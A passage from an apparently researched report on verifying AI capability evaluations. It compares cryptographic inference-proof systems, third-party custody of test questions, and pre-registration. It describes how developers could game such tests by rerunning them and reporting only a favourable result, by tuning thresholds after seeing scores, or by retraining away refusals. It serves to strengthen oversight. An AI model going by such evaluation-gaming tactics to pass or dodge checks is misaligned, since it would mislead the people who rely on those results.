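| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

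Proving an output with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For FlashProve, Pogorelec (2026) gives a factor of 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But running a model is cheap, and Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving 440 answers of that length to a test like Meta's would cost about $28 and take one graphics chip about 11 hours.

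Neither system is ready to certify the result of a weapons test. Both prove the computations of a model converted to use only whole numbers, because rounding errors in ordinary arithmetic vary from one machine to another. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within two points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but a developer would still have to show that the conversion preserves dangerous skills equally well.

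Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to work out a closed model's weights. Anyone who checks a batch of proofs also learns the questions in it. Sable therefore suits open-weight models and auditors who are allowed to see the test. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and a dangerous answer might run to thousands. FlashProve can also check a whole reply, but to a looser standard.

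If another AI model marks the answers, as in Meta's bottleneck tests, the developer would have to prove both the answers and the marking. Faster checks may help with the volume. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a sample of the calculation, but gives a weaker guarantee.

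### Leaving the questions with a third party

Much of this technology is unnecessary if everyone trusts the same organisation to keep the questions. That organisation stores the test on its own machines, runs each model on it and reports the scores. The American standards agency, NIST, does this in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The first three tasks involve image analysis, so the programme doesn't yet cover anything dangerous. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will accept only a few models at first and grow in four phases.

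Once a developer has published a model's weights, a third party can download them, as CAISI did when it ran its private PortBench test on GLM-5.2. Testing a closed or unreleased model is harder, because either the developer has to hand over the weights or the third party has to send its questions through the API, where the developer could record them. After an API test, a cautious organisation would assume that the developer has the questions, and so would use new ones in its next test. MLCommons keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed, and the Gemini pilot drew on it. But replacing biology tasks written by experts would be slow and expensive.

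The public has to trust the third party to guard the questions and resist pressure from developers. Few organisations could safely hold a test about chemical weapons. But the third party can read the questions and judge whether they are good, something no cryptographic proof can establish.

### What a valid proof can leave out

South and colleagues accept that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, OpenAI could have published a valid proof that gpt-oss, before retraining, scored about zero on biological weapons questions, but the proof would not have shown what the model could do once someone removed its refusals.

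A developer can also repeat a test and prove only the result it likes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run, and the runs are independent. In five runs, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 0.83

The developer could publish a genuine signed certificate for that run and never mention the other four.

Pre-registration makes selective reporting harder if the plan lists every test, the number of runs, and how the developer will combine those runs. Readers will then notice if a test or run is missing from the results. The developer also has to promise to reveal everything it registered. Otherwise it could post ten fingerprints, one for each possible threshold, and later reveal only the convenient one.

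A developer that owns the questions can still run the test privately before registering its plan. If it sees that the model passes only five tasks, it can then register a threshold of seven. Leaving the questions with a third party prevents this, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

Pre-registration helps only partly with elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The developer can commit to a minimum effort, such as twelve attempts at each task, web access and a set amount of retraining. Critics can object in advance if the minimum is too low, and an auditor can later check that the developer met it. But a cleverer attacker might still get the model to do more. Pre-registration also can't fix a test that measures the wrong skill. If the threshold is public, though, experts can object to a lenient one before the weights are released.

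Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, as OpenAI did when it switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA. A developer could post a dated amendment explaining the change before running the new test, and leave the original plan online.

### Checking a release and checking a refusal

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain and retest a model once its weights are published. The results come too late to undo the release, as they did for GLM-5.3, but they can expose a careless or dishonest decision. If the developer withholds the weights, outsiders cannot test the model unless the developer gives them access.

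The public will therefore hear more often about dangerous models that were released than about safe models that were withheld. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, honest developers passed 40 dangerous models and failed 90 safe ones. Independent testers could find the 40 by downloading and examining them. Nobody outside the companies would learn that the 90 had been safe, at least until a competitor published something similar. Developers could reverse those refusals later, but until then users would go without 90 useful models. A public record that contained only the bad releases would lead people to underestimate what users lose when developers are cautious.

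Companies can also gain from exaggerating a danger, because it gives them a respectable reason to keep a valuable model to themselves and makes the model look powerful. Anthropic's partners could check its claims about Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's long list of fixes to Firefox suggests that the claims were largely true. Outsiders had no comparable way to check the high chemical and biological risk rating that Meta gave Muse Spark.

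Enclaves and proofs are therefore more useful for checking decisions to withhold weights than decisions to release them. A developer could post the fingerprint of the weights it is withholding, let a third party test them in an enclave, and publish the signed score. Sceptics might still suspect the developer of testing a version it had deliberately made more dangerous, since there is no download to compare with the fingerprint. If the developer sells access to the model, it could respond by using a system like FlashProve to prove that its customers' responses come from the same weights. If it keeps the model entirely private, someone would have to examine its internal records to find out whether it tested the model it had planned to release.
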